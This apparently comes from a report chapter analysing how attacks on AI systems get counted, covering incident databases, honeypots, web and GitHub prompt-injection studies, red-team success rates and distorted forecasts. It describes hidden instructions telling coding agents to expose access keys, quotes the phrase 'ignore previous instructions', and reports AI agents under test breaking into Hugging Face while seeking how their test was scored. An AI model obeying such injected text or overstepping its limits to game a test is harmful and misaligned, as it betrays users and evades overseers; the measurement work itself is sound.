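None of these totals is a count of attacks on AI systems. In the 2025 edition, ENISA wrote that publicly available evidence suggested misuse of AI tools was more frequent than direct attempts to compromise AI systems, but gave no figure for either. ENISA also sorted cases by threat category and placed 98.5% of them under mobile devices, the web, industrial systems and supply chains. A poisoned AI model would probably fall under supply chains. Help Net Security, covering the 2026 edition, reports that AI applications have become targets because they may connect to sensitive files and credentials, but it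 gives no count.

Such a count would be hard to produce from this material. ENISA identified the method of intrusion in only 5.2% of the unauthorised-access incidents in the 2026 edition, or about 170 cases. For the other 3,090 or so, ENISA's data don't show whether the attacker got in through an AI assistant or by another route, such as an old password.

| Collection | Source material | What gets in | Unit | Size | Attacks on AI systems |
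|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Press, public documents and other published reports | Specific events with harm or a near miss | Event, with all its reports attached | Over 750 in September 2024 | Not a separate type of record |
| OECD monitor | News articles | Events that language models classify as incidents or hazards | Group of articles about one event | About 10 or 30 new ones a day | Not a separate class |
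| MITRE ATLAS | Contributions from companies and researchers | Attacks on AI systems, including exercises | Case study | 42 or 57 | All, but not all by real adversaries |
| ENISA, 2026 edition | Mostly open sources, plus information from EU countries and partners | Cyber incidents affecting the EU in 2025 | Incident | 8,257 | Discussed without a count |

### One break-in or 700 attackers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the case and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

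Under the AI Incident Database's rules, this case would normally count as one incident. Atherton and McGregor allow editors to treat a coordinated campaign as a single event if the actors, tools, targets and objective are the same, and they warn against creating a record for every target or transaction. An analyst who counted attackers would get 700. If a collection held 50 other attacks, each by one attacker, adding this case would raise the total to 51 by the first method and 750 by the second.

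The OECD's monitor could produce a number in between. It adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably become a separate event. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and the investigators' reports followed in late August. Each round of news could have created another record, unless the software matched the summaries to the same event.

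The event can also be classified in different ways. Hugging Face stores and distributes AI models, so a break-in there can count as an attack on AI infrastructure. It was also an AI-enabled attack, because AI agents carried it out. But OpenAI hadn't told them to attack Hugging Face, and METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. Someone who uses "attack" only for acts by hostile people would call it a failed safety test.

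All three descriptions are reasonable, and one record could include all of them. But if one table lists the event as an attack on AI and another lists it as an AI-enabled attack, adding the tables together counts one break-in twice. If one analyst classifies it as an attack on AI and another as an accident, their 2026 counts of AI attacks will differ, even if both are careful and know about the same events.

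Counting victims causes a similar problem. In one of ENISA's examples, criminals used ransomware against a single IT supplier in Sweden, and the effects reached about 200 local and regional governments. In a survey, all of them could truthfully report an attack, though there was only one. As more companies buy their AI from the same few suppliers, the number of organisations affected by attacks on AI could exceed the number of attacks by just as much.

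### Why the count can rise when the attack rate doesn't

The number of attacks in a collection depends on more than how often attackers strike:

**recorded attacks = systems in use × attacks per system × share published × share accepted**

An incident database can gain more cases each year even when the attack rate stays the same. Suppose companies run 100,000 AI systems, and attackers strike 1% of them once each in a year. If 4% of those 1,000 attacks become public and the database's editors accept half of the public ones, the database gains 20 cases. The next year, companies run 150,000 systems and the attack rate is still 1%, but 6% of the 1,500 attacks become public and editors accept 60% of those. The database gains 54 cases, 170% more than the year before.

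Each of these factors can change in practice, most obviously the number of systems. In *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*, the OECD expects a surge in AI incidents simply because AI is in widespread use. Aviation statistics can adjust for greater use by counting deaths per passenger mile. By that measure, air travel deaths have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database's website. The raw number of deaths would understate the improvement, since people fly much more than they did then. No collection of AI incidents has a comparable measure of use.

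Press attention affects the share of attacks that become public. ENISA warns that more reporting of a threat may reflect the audience's interest rather than more attacks. This matters most for the OECD's monitor, which takes its events from the news. The OECD plans to add an open submission process, court rulings and regulators' decisions as sources, which would have a similar effect. So would a law requiring companies to report AI breaches.

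Editors' rules affect the last factor. In the October 2026 version of their guide, Atherton and McGregor clarify that a campaign and one of the events within it may have separate records if both are useful and well documented. That is sensible for people who search the database, but it means one series of attacks can add more than one to the total.

Counts of attackers have the same weakness. CERT-EU's count of threat actors rose from 110 to 174, but this is not clear evidence of growing danger, because investigators may give the same people two names. Groups borrow each other's methods and change their own, which makes them hard to tell apart. ENISA concluded that this leads to a "virtually inflated and scattered threat landscape", as Professional Security's *EU Threat Landscape* quotes it.

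### Breaches that companies keep to themselves

HiddenLayer reported that 45% of organisations in the 2025 edition of its survey and 53% in the 2026 edition had kept quiet about a breach. These figures give some idea of how many cases never reach an incident collection. In the 2026 survey, 85% nevertheless supported mandatory disclosure.

If 45% of victims keep quiet and each victim has had one breach, the true number of breaches is 1.8 times the number disclosed. If 53% keep quiet, it is 2.1 times. If secrecy really rose from 45% to 53%, disclosed breaches would fall by about 15% even if the true number stayed the same, so a falling count is no better as evidence than a rising one.

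The two percentages are too vague to use as a correction, though. HiddenLayer's releases don't make clear whether the percentages are of all respondents or only of those with a breach. The 2026 wording isn't explicitly limited to AI breaches, and neither release identifies who wasn't told, which could mean the police, a regulator, customers or the press. A breach reported to a regulator may still never appear in any public database.

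The increase from 45% to 53% may not be real. With 250 respondents in each edition, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of about 17. The figures also leave out breaches that companies didn't notice. They are good evidence that public collections miss cases, but they don't show whether the true number is twice or a hundred times as high.

### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

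Biologists use a method called *capture-recapture* to estimate the size of animal populations they can't count directly. They catch some fish from a lake, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

The same reasoning works with two lists of incidents. Suppose one database has 40 attacks on AI systems, another has 30, and 6 appear in both. The first list contains 6 of the 30 cases on the second, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all cases, there must be 200 in total:

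**estimated total = cases on list A × cases on list B ÷ cases on both = 40 × 30 ÷ 6 = 200**

The two lists contain 64 different cases between them, so 136 would be missing from both.

With only six shared cases, chance has a large effect on the estimate. Four shared cases would give 300, and nine would give 133. The Chapman estimator, a version of the formula for small samples, gives about 181, with a 95% interval of roughly 80 to 280.

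A bigger problem is that the method works only if the lists are independent, meaning that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Lists that draw on the news are not independent. Suppose there are 200 attacks, but the press covers only 100 of them, and both databases take their cases from the press. The lists would then share about 12 cases (40 × 30 ÷ 100), and the formula would give a total of 100, leaving out the 100 attacks the press didn't cover.

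The estimate can also be too high. If one list mostly covers chatbots and the other mostly covers malicious model files, they may share only 2 cases, which raises the estimate to 600. Mismatched units can also distort the estimate. If the OECD's software splits one break-in into three events, a researcher has to recognise that all three match a single record in the AI Incident Database.

A better second list would come from a source other than the news, such as insurance claims or confidential reports to a regulator. Even then, an attack that nobody noticed cannot appear on either list, so no calculation from the lists can account for it.

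### What a case can establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that a type of attack happens outside the laboratory. In its 2025 threat-landscape report, ENISA said that attackers had used poisoned AI models and packages in a public software library to distribute malware. It also described a way to hide malicious instructions in the configuration files of AI coding assistants, which it called an attack vector. The second example shows only that an attack is possible, so a company deciding what to defend against first has more reason to worry about the poisoned models.

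Case reports also show how an attack unfolds, including what the attacker tried first and which safeguard failed. Defenders need these details, which they can't get from a survey's percentage of companies whose chatbots were attacked. MITRE has started to turn such knowledge into exercises that companies can run on their own systems. The first ones included prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

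Finally, cases set a minimum for the number of attacks, provided somebody has checked them and removed the duplicates. If investigators have confirmed five separate attacks on chatbots in a year, there were at least five. The AI Incident Database records allegations and the OECD's monitor relies on unverified articles, so their raw totals aren't safe minimums. If the number of systems is known, a confirmed count also gives a minimum rate. Five attacks on 10,000 chatbots would mean at least 0.0005 attacks per chatbot that year, though the true rate could still be 50, as in the invented example of the 200 AI assistants.

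## Sensor data and test attacks

Security companies and researchers collect telemetry that records some attacks even if the victim never notices and no journalist hears of them. This telemetry contains far more events than any incident database and produces some of the largest figures in the field, often tens of thousands of "attacks" at a time. What counts as one attack depends on the kind of sensor.

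### What each sensor counts

An AI *honeypot* is a decoy that imitates a server running a model. It has no legitimate users, so every request is uninvited, though not necessarily malicious. Operators usually count requests or sessions (groups of requests from one source within a short time). Someone who asks the decoy for its list of models once a minute adds 1,440 requests to the daily count.

A *filter* checks each message sent to a real AI application for signs of an attack before the model reads it. Each flagged message normally counts as one attack, so a person who tries 50 wordings of the same trick adds 50 to the total. Most messages are harmless, so false alarms are a much bigger problem than in a honeypot.

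A *repository scan* looks for harmful material already published, such as malware inside a model file. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024 and were still finding some a year later. This count doesn't show how many companies, if any, each model infected, so it can't confirm or refute HiddenLayer's finding that 45% of AI breaches came from malware in downloaded models.

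A *provider's own logs* contain the queries to its models and the accounts that sent them. Suppose a rival opens 200 accounts and sends 5,000 queries from each to train an imitation of the model. The provider could report one million malicious queries, 200 malicious accounts or one attempted theft. Outsiders can't easily check any of these counts, because the logs also contain customers' private conversations.

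### Visitors to decoy servers

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" between October 2025 and January 2026. Its honeypots imitated Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own machine. Two internet addresses accounted for 80,469 (88%) of the sessions, all within eleven days. They sent trivial prompts, such as "hi" and a question about the number of US states, probably to find out which model would answer.

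GreyNoise thinks a professional attacker was building a list of targets, since both addresses had a history of trying to exploit other software. It also describes a campaign that tried to make the servers contact outside addresses, and says the people behind it were "probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters" (bug bounty hunters look for security holes for a reward). So on GreyNoise's reading, most of the sessions came from one operator looking for servers to attack later, and some of the others may have been well-meant. Hackread's headline was *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers*, but the sessions reached only decoys, and GreyNoise had set up the fake servers.

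GreyNoise doesn't give the number of honeypots, so readers can't calculate how many sessions each one received. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses to four Ollama honeypots over 84 days from June to September 2026, or about 870 requests per honeypot per day. Two of the honeypots ran on a commercial cloud service and two at a university.

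In 79% of the requests, the visitor only asked for information about the software or the models on the server. Another 19% used a model, most often to ask for simple arithmetic, which is a quick way to check that it works. The remaining 1.4% tried to download, upload, create or delete models. Some requests were clearly attacks, such as attempts to read stored passwords and to install software that mines cryptocurrency. But Elzer and colleagues don't say what share of all requests was hostile, and they warn against treating all traffic to a public server as malicious, because legitimate research projects scan the internet all the time.

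A few addresses sent a large share of the requests. The median address sent two or three requests to a honeypot, while the busiest sent 63,690 to a single honeypot, about 22% of all requests in the study. Traffic also varied by location. The simpler of the two honeypot designs received 3.3 times as many requests in the cloud as at the university.

These differences make it risky to extrapolate from a few decoys. A search engine for internet-connected devices lists nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers. If each received 870 requests a day and every request were counted as an attack, the total for Ollama alone would exceed six billion attacks a year, even though most would be requests for a list of models.

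Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, recorded less traffic but identified a set of clearly hostile requests. Their single server imitated 14 AI services for eight weeks between May and July 2026 and received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Of those addresses, 71% sent only one request, and many belonged to well-known scanning services. But 601 requests, or 2.5% of the total, carried a program that would have searched the server for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attacker. These requests came from three addresses, 0.1% of the sources, and all three used similar tools, so one group may have been behind them.

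Both percentages are minimums, since some of the other visitors may also have planned attacks. A capable attacker can also recognise this decoy by asking it a question that requires reasoning, because it has no real model behind it. Hammouchi and Lenzini present their deployment as a test of the instrument and decline to draw conclusions about attacks in general.

Zenity Labs, a security vendor's research team, was less cautious about similar traffic. Between February and June 2026, its honeypots received about 60,000 requests that only checked whether a server was working or which version it ran. Zenity Labs acknowledged that well-meaning researchers use the same techniques and that it had not verified anyone's intent, but concluded that the "sheer volume of requests" suggested a broader malicious campaign.

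Traffic volume is poor evidence of intent, since one automated source alone sent about 23,000 greetings. Zenity Labs has a better argument, which is that several security services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses as suspicious or malicious. That would support calling much of the traffic hostile reconnaissance, although a service may flag an address only because it scans a lot.

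### Hidden instructions on web pages and GitHub

Honeypots only record attackers who connect to them, so they are unsuitable for detecting *indirect* prompt injection, where the attacker leaves instructions in a document for an AI to read. Researchers have to search for such documents instead.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". They found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 of them as real instructions to AI systems. These were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

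Website operators placed 81% of these instructions on their own sites, and common aims included protecting content and identifying AI bots, so many of the instructions are not attacks in the usual sense. The most frequent type told the AI to return random numbers. Duplicates also inflate the count. The 12,075 instructions in the archive came from 285 websites, and one instruction, which asked for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two websites.

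Google searched the same public archive and reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so it is unclear whether the rise is significant. An increase from 25 cases to 33 could easily be chance, unlike one from 2,500 to 3,300. The archive's monthly snapshots also range from two to three billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for their size.

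The closest thing to a real attack rate comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Many projects there use AI agents to sort bug reports and review proposed changes. GitHub lets users include comments that people don't see on the page but agents usually receive. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes an ordinary-looking bug report whose hidden comment told a project's agent to expose an access key.

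They examined 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments from August 2025 to September 2026:

- 4.9 million contained hidden text, after the removal of routine markers left by software.
- 2,281 contained hidden text aimed at an AI agent.
- 43 were attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items.

Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack only if it tries to turn someone else's agent against that person's interests. Two thirds of the 2,281 cases were notes that projects left for their own agents, and most of the rest restricted what agents could do or told them how to write. All of these can look like prompt injection to software that examines only the words.

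The authors work for Radware, a security company, so they have the same commercial interest as other vendors. But they published their detection tool and every finding, so a sceptic can check all 43 attacks.

The 43 are still a minimum, since the search covered only hidden text in public projects. The exposure figure is also a count of documents rather than agents, so a poisoned bug report counts once whether 100 agents read it or none do.

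| Source | Period | Sensors or material | Count | Share judged hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | Honeypots, number not given | 91,403 sessions | 88% from one suspected attacker looking for targets |
| Zenity Labs | February to June 2026 | Honeypots, number not given | About 60,000 basic checks | Suspected from volume and reputation; no share given |
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | Eight weeks, May to July 2026 | 1 honeypot | 24,192 requests | At least 2.5% |
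| Elzer and colleagues | June to September 2026 | 4 honeypots | 290,887 requests | No overall share given |
| Khodayari and colleagues | October 2025 archive | 1.2 billion web addresses | 12,075 instructions to AI | Mixed aims |
| Nakibly and Babo | August 2025 to September 2026 | 142.7 million GitHub items | 2,281 hidden texts for AI | 1.9% (43) |

### Why false alarms swamp rare attacks

Automatic detectors make the same two errors as survey respondents. They miss some attacks and raise alarms over harmless events:

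**alarms = attacks × share detected + harmless events × false alarm rate**

Suppose a company's chatbot receives one million harmless queries and 500 attacks in a year. A filter that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless queries raises 450 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. If the vendor reports all 10,450 as attacks, its count is about 21 times the true number, and only about 4% of the alarms are real.

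The total number of alarms is also nearly useless for spotting a trend in attacks. If attacks double to 1,000, alarms rise by only 4%, to 10,900. But if attacks stay at 500 and ordinary use of the chatbot doubles, alarms rise by 96%, to 20,450. A vendor could then report that attacks had almost doubled when only ordinary use had grown.

Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.01% would leave 100 false alarms beside the 450 correct ones, which is good enough for many purposes but not for GitHub. With 43 attacks in 142.7 million items, even one false alarm per million items would produce about 143 false alarms, more than three for every real attack. Sophos describes the same difficulty, with a single threat sometimes hidden among billions of events.

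Nakibly and Babo tested what a simple phrase search would have found in one month of GitHub data. After they removed some obvious false matches, 123 candidates remained, and 116 of them were also false. Of these, 53 happened to contain a phrase such as "return exactly", and 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted an attack. Google also found that most of its initial matches on the web were harmless, and many were educational material about prompt injection. A detector that relies on phrases can therefore show a rise in attacks because more people are writing about them.

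In all three studies of hidden instructions, people checked the initial matches, so the final figures are much lower. Nobody can check every alarm from a filter that handles millions of private conversations a day, but a vendor could check a random sample of, say, 500 and publish the share that were real. Readers would learn far more from that share than from the total number of alarms.

### Customers, duplicates and new sensors

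A vendor's telemetry covers only the organisations that installed its product. Sophos draws on more than 625,000 customers, far more than any survey, but they are not a random sample. Companies that buy security software may be larger, work in more exposed industries, or have already had a security incident. They may also block attacks that would succeed elsewhere. As with surveys, adding more customers doesn't remove this bias.

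Telemetry counts also rise when a vendor gains customers, just as incident counts rise when companies use more AI. Dividing by the number of customers helps, but it doesn't correct for changes in the kind of customer. Suppose 100 small firms have 10 attacks each in one year, and the next year the vendor also signs up 20 banks that have 100 each. The average rises from 10 to 25 attacks per customer, although nobody has been attacked more often. The vendor would have to compare the same 100 firms in both years to see whether attacks on them had increased.

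Coverage can also shrink. For part of their study, Nakibly and Babo used GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub. By August 2026, it held only about 2% of the bug reports in their own complete collection. Anyone counting attacks in the archive alone would have concluded that attacks had almost disappeared.

Even when sensor coverage stays constant, one busy scanner can create a trend. In one week of March 2026, scanning for Ollama servers rose by 38% to 51,801 sessions, about 0.02% of all the sessions GreyNoise observed, according to its *Weekly Intel OnePager* (2026). The same issue reported a 513% rise in scanning of industrial control systems, which GreyNoise judged mostly benign because much of the traffic looked like that of ordinary scanning services.

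Counting source addresses as well as requests can reduce such distortions, but one attacker can rent dozens of addresses. GreyNoise found that the campaign it attributed to researchers used 62 addresses in 27 countries, and nearly all the traffic had the same technical fingerprint. Counting requests, addresses or countries would overstate the number of attackers. Grouping traffic by shared tools gives a closer estimate, although two unrelated people can use the same tool.

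### What sensors do better than surveys

Log entries have exact dates, while a survey respondent may report last year's breach as this year's. Logs can also show changes over hours or days, which a yearly questionnaire cannot. Hammouchi and Lenzini saw the first requests within hours of connecting their server. They also found that an expanded version of the password-stealing program appeared three days after the original, which suggests that someone was actively developing it.

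Sensors also keep a record of what the attacker did. A honeypot log shows whether a visitor asked for a list of models or tried to steal a key, while a company answering a survey may report only that somebody attacked its AI. Analysts can use a better definition of an attack to recount attacks in the same logs years later, but a survey sponsor that wants to change its definition of "breach" has to run a new survey.

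Sensor data are most useful for measuring change, provided the coverage stays the same. From June to September 2026, Nakibly and Babo collected every new public bug report and proposed change on GitHub. Hidden text aimed at AI rose from 7.0 to 15.4 cases per million items. Because this is a rate, growth in GitHub can't explain the increase. But the count includes projects' notes to their own agents, which grew fivefold, so the increase doesn't show that attacks doubled. The 43 attacks in the data are too few to show a reliable monthly trend.

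None of this measures the share of companies that have been attacked. Public honeypots mainly measure what happens to a server that anyone can reach. They show little about an assistant that only employees can use, and nothing about a poisoned model that a company has downloaded.

### Attacks made in tests

Threat-landscape reports often print the results of red teaming, or test attacks, beside survey figures and sensor counts. The usual measure is an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve their goal. It relates to real attacks as follows:

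**expected successful attacks = attempts × success rate**

One of the largest public tests was a 2025 competition that the AI testing company Gray Swan organised with the UK AI Security Institute. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, for example by revealing private data, and more than 60,000 attempts (about 3.3%) succeeded.

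If a company's agent were as vulnerable as those in the competition and attackers tried 10 times a year, the company could expect 0.33 successful attacks a year, or one every three years. With 10,000 attempts a year, it could expect 333. The competition can't show which number of attempts is more realistic, because its own total of 1.8 million reflects how many people entered and how persistent they were.

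Success rates also depend on what counts as one try. If each attempt has a 3.3% chance and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once:

**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − success rate)^attempts**

A report could therefore say that the same agent resists 97% of attacks or that 97% of attackers succeed against it. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures and some agents have a weakness that can be exploited every time. Even so, a percentage from a test means little unless the report also gives the number of tries each attacker had.

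Two of the 2026 studies tested instructions that people had published, so their results are more relevant to everyday risk than those of a contest among skilled attackers. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing such instructions. Smaller models followed the instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its original structure, which helps a model distinguish content from commands.

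Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, or about eight. No attack worked when the researchers removed the hidden comments before the model read the text.

Their study is unusual in estimating both factors. If every targeted project had used that small model and let it read the hidden comments, about eight of the 142.7 million items would have led to a successful attack. If every project had removed the comments first, the expected number would have been zero. The real number is unknown because the tests took place offline and the projects' agents may have had other safeguards or weaknesses.

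The web study has no comparable count of attempts. Each time an AI reads a page with a hidden instruction, that is a new attempt, so the 9,676 pages could represent millions of attempts or almost none. Estimating the number would require logs of which pages AI agents visit.

The number of attempts and the success rate can also influence each other. Google points out that attackers weigh costs against benefits, so they may try more often once an attack starts working. If a defence halves the success rate, some attackers may give up, while others may try twice as often. Multiplying last year's attempts by this year's success rate can therefore give the wrong number of successful attacks, even if both figures are accurate.

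### The attacks that researchers study

A success rate is even less informative when real attackers don't use the method that researchers tested. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2022 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, argues that this is often the case and that real attackers tend to use simpler and cheaper tricks. A gradient shows how each small change to an input would alter a model's output. Researchers use gradients to design tiny changes that make a model misjudge a picture, for example, but this usually requires detailed knowledge of the model.

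Similarly, Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States argued in 2025 that if an attacker already has access, an ordinary cyber attack on the AI part of a system is often more practical than a mathematical one. An attacker who can replace the model file doesn't need to calculate how to fool the model. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues doubted how much access attackers really get, which is consistent with this argument.

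The newer sensor data mostly agree. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the instructions on web pages simply told the AI to do something else, and that 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases. Google saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025, and mostly found individuals who seemed to be running experiments or playing pranks. The password-stealing program in Hammouchi and Lenzini's honeypot relied on a feature that starts other programs, so it didn't need to trick a model.

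Simple attacks can still be carefully prepared. One in five of the attacks on GitHub mentioned the real tools or output fields of the agent they targeted, so the attacker must have studied the project first. More than half targeted agents that maintainers use to sort reports, review code or run automated tasks. A tailored attack like this needs no mathematics, but it is more dangerous than a web page containing a request for random numbers aimed at any AI that reads it.

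Sophisticated attacks may seem rare partly because of how people look for them. Khodayari and colleagues and Google both started from known phrases, so they would have missed an attacker who used original wording. A filter that searches for suspicious text would also miss an image altered using gradients. This objection applies less to Nakibly and Babo, who started from all hidden text regardless of wording and still found only 43 attacks. But their method can't rule out the subtler attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues had in mind, which don't depend on written instructions.

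## Predictions in threat-landscape reports

Some of the most quoted figures on attacks against AI systems began as forecasts rather than counts of attacks. In the best known, Gartner predicted that attackers would make heavy use of data poisoning, model theft and *adversarial samples* (inputs altered so that a model misjudges them). Apruzzese and colleagues later argued that real attackers tend to use simpler methods instead.

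### A forecast that outlived its deadline

Gartner (2019) presented its ten technology trends for 2020 at a conference in October 2019. In the e-book version, Gartner's *Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2020* (2020), the forecast is that "through 2022, 30% of all AI cyberattacks" would use one of the three methods against AI-powered systems. A year after the conference, Microsoft, in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), quoted it in full, with its deadline and publication date. Other writers were less careful:

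- CIO Dive, covering the 2019 presentation, left out the word "AI" and wrote that Gartner expected 30% of cyberattacks to use these methods by 2022. That total would include every phishing email and ransomware attack in the world.
- Abigail Maines of HiddenLayer wrote in SC Media in late 2022 that 30% of AI cyberattacks would have used them "this year alone". She listed this among the leading findings of an October 2022 Gartner report, so a three-year-old forecast looked like a new result.
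- Dash (2023), in *How Common are Adversarial Attacks on AI?*, an article on the website of Bosch's AI security business, still wrote "Gartner predicts" eight months after the deadline, but cut the words "through 2022".
- VentureBeat also repeated the forecast without its deadline, in an article that cites a government report from 2024.

Dash also copied Microsoft's 2020 sentence about a notable increase in attacks "during the last four years", which readers in 2023 would have applied to the wrong four years. VentureBeat credits a 2023 Gartner report with the claim that nearly 30% of organisations using AI had experienced data poisoning. This claim may misstate the forecast by turning a predicted share of attacks into a measured share of organisations, or the similar numbers may be a coincidence.

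We can't tell whether the forecast came true, because nobody counted the AI cyberattacks that took place through 2022. The meaning of "AI cyberattack" is also unclear. Gartner printed the forecast on a page about both attacks on AI systems and attackers' use of AI, next to an example of a phishing email written with machine learning. Suppose 300 attacks used the three methods, 700 others hit AI systems in different ways, and 9,000 used AI against ordinary targets. The three methods' share is 30% if only attacks on AI systems count, but 3% if attacks that use AI count too.

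Even if we knew whether the forecast came true, we wouldn't know how often attacks happen, because it gives only a share, like HiddenLayer's one in eight. Less than three weeks after the forecast's deadline, Microsoft's *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions* (2023) described attacks on machine learning as "not common today". The forecast and Microsoft's description could both be correct, because 30% of a small total is also small.

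### What Gartner's own survey found

Before the forecast expired, Gartner asked about AI incidents in an online survey of 699 people, run between October and December 2021. Their organisations were in the US, Germany and the UK, and had deployed AI or intended to within three years. Gartner (2022) reported that 41% of the organisations had "previously had a known AI privacy breach or security incident". Of those organisations, 60% said that an internal party had compromised data. VentureBeat also reported that 27% of the incidents were malicious attacks on the organisation's AI infrastructure, a figure that isn't in Gartner's release.

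If the 27% is a share of the affected organisations, the share of all organisations that had such an attack is:

**0.41 × 0.27 = 0.11**

That is about 11%, or 77 of the 699. The figure is approximate because VentureBeat describes the 27% as a share of incidents, and some organisations may have had several. It is also not a yearly rate, because the question had no time limit, which raises the figure. Some of the organisations had no AI to attack yet, which lowers it. In Gartner's 2025 survey, 29% reported an attack on generative AI infrastructure within 12 months, but the two surveys had different respondents and questions, so the figures don't establish a trend.

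Maines confused the survey with the forecast when she wrote that two in five organisations "will have experienced" a breach. The respondents had described past events. She also wrote that one in four of those breaches were adversarial attacks, but an attack on AI infrastructure can be an ordinary break-in to a server.

Gartner concluded that companies often worried about the wrong people. About half were most worried about malicious hackers, and a similar share about competitors, partners or other third parties, but most companies that had an incident blamed an insider. A security manager who planned around the 30% forecast would have prepared for poisoned data and stolen models, but limiting employees' access might have prevented more incidents.

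### HiddenLayer's six predictions for 2025

The release for HiddenLayer's 2025 edition ended with six predictions for that year.

| Prediction | Is the event defined? | Date | What could settle it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI becomes a target | No: "new wave" has no size | 2025 | Counts of attacks on agents in 2024 and 2025 | Attacks on agents exist, but there is no 2024 count to compare |
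| Digital content suffers a "near-total erosion of trust" | No | 2025 | The same survey of public trust before and after | Deepfake fraud still works, which counts against it |
| Organisations add attacks on AI to standard red-team exercises | Partly: no number of organisations | 2025 | A repeat of HiddenLayer's own question on red teaming | Starting point of 16%; unsettled |
| Formal incident-response guidelines for AI appear for the first time | Mostly | 2025 | The guidelines and their publication dates | Most security teams still lacked clear processes in March 2026 |
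| Fraud, misinformation and network attacks escalate as AI evolves | No | 2025 | Separate counts of attacks with and without AI | IBM's share of AI-enabled breaches rose from 16% to 25%, possibly on different bases |
| Attacks on AI-capable devices intensify | Partly: no threshold | 2025 | Telemetry that separates these devices from others | Unsettled |

The prediction about agents looks the most successful. HiddenLayer expected phishing and data leaks through agents to be a "hot topic", and they were, but security companies help decide what the industry talks about. There is less evidence of actual attacks. Trend Micro (2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that could have let an attacker steal data by injecting commands. Microsoft disclosed and patched it in June 2025, and Trend Micro doesn't report that anyone exploited it. Trend Micro's researchers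 also built their own agent, Pandora, and found that instructions hidden in a web page could make it leak stored chats and other users' files.

Real attackers have also targeted agents, as in the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub. But a "new wave" implies that there were fewer attacks before, and the GitHub data begin in August 2025, too late to show that. HiddenLayer was right about the direction of the change, but nobody knows how large it was.

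The prediction about incident response is easier to check because guidelines are dated documents. A single guideline from 2025 would fulfil it, even if no company followed it, provided there was no earlier one, since HiddenLayer wrote "for the first time". HiddenLayer also expected "playbooks", which are step-by-step instructions for handling an incident. If it meant that companies would have their own, the evidence is against the prediction. Gartner (2026) reported in March that most security teams still lacked clear processes for AI-related incidents.

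"Near-total erosion of trust" can't be checked without deciding whose trust to measure, in what, and how little of it would have to remain. If the share of people who believed a typical news video fell from 80% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, some might call that erosion, but most people would still believe the video. There is some indirect evidence against the strongest reading, that trust has almost disappeared. Gartner (2026) wrote in June that attackers' use of deepfakes for fraud was commonplace, and criminals would have little reason to use them if hardly anyone believed the voices or faces.

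HiddenLayer titled its prediction about devices "AI-Powered Cyberattacks", which suggests attackers using AI, but the text describes attacks on computers with AI chips. Two people who agree on what happened in 2025 could therefore score the prediction differently.

### The 93% who expected daily attacks

Trend Micro opened the same report by claiming that 93% of security leaders were "bracing for daily AI attacks in 2025", but named no source in the text. The figure almost certainly comes from Netacea's *Cyber security in the age of offensive AI*, a survey of 440 British and American businesses with average online revenue of $1.9 billion. Netacea sells protection against bots, which are automated programs that attack or misuse websites.

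The deadline changed several times, beginning in Netacea's own report:

| Text | When respondents expected daily attacks |
|---|---|
| Netacea's report, foreword | Within the next 6 months |
| Netacea's report, later chapter | In the next year |
| Netacea's press release, April 2024 | By the end of 2024 |
| Security Magazine | By 2025 |
| Trend Micro | In 2025 |

SecurityInfoWatch's *AI-driven cyber attacks to be the norm within a year* (2024) reproduces the press release. Security Magazine's *93% of security leaders anticipate daily AI attacks by 2025* also changed the prediction slightly. Netacea wrote that businesses expected to face daily attacks themselves, but Security Magazine wrote that AI cyberattacks would become "a daily occurrence", which could mean one a day anywhere in the world.

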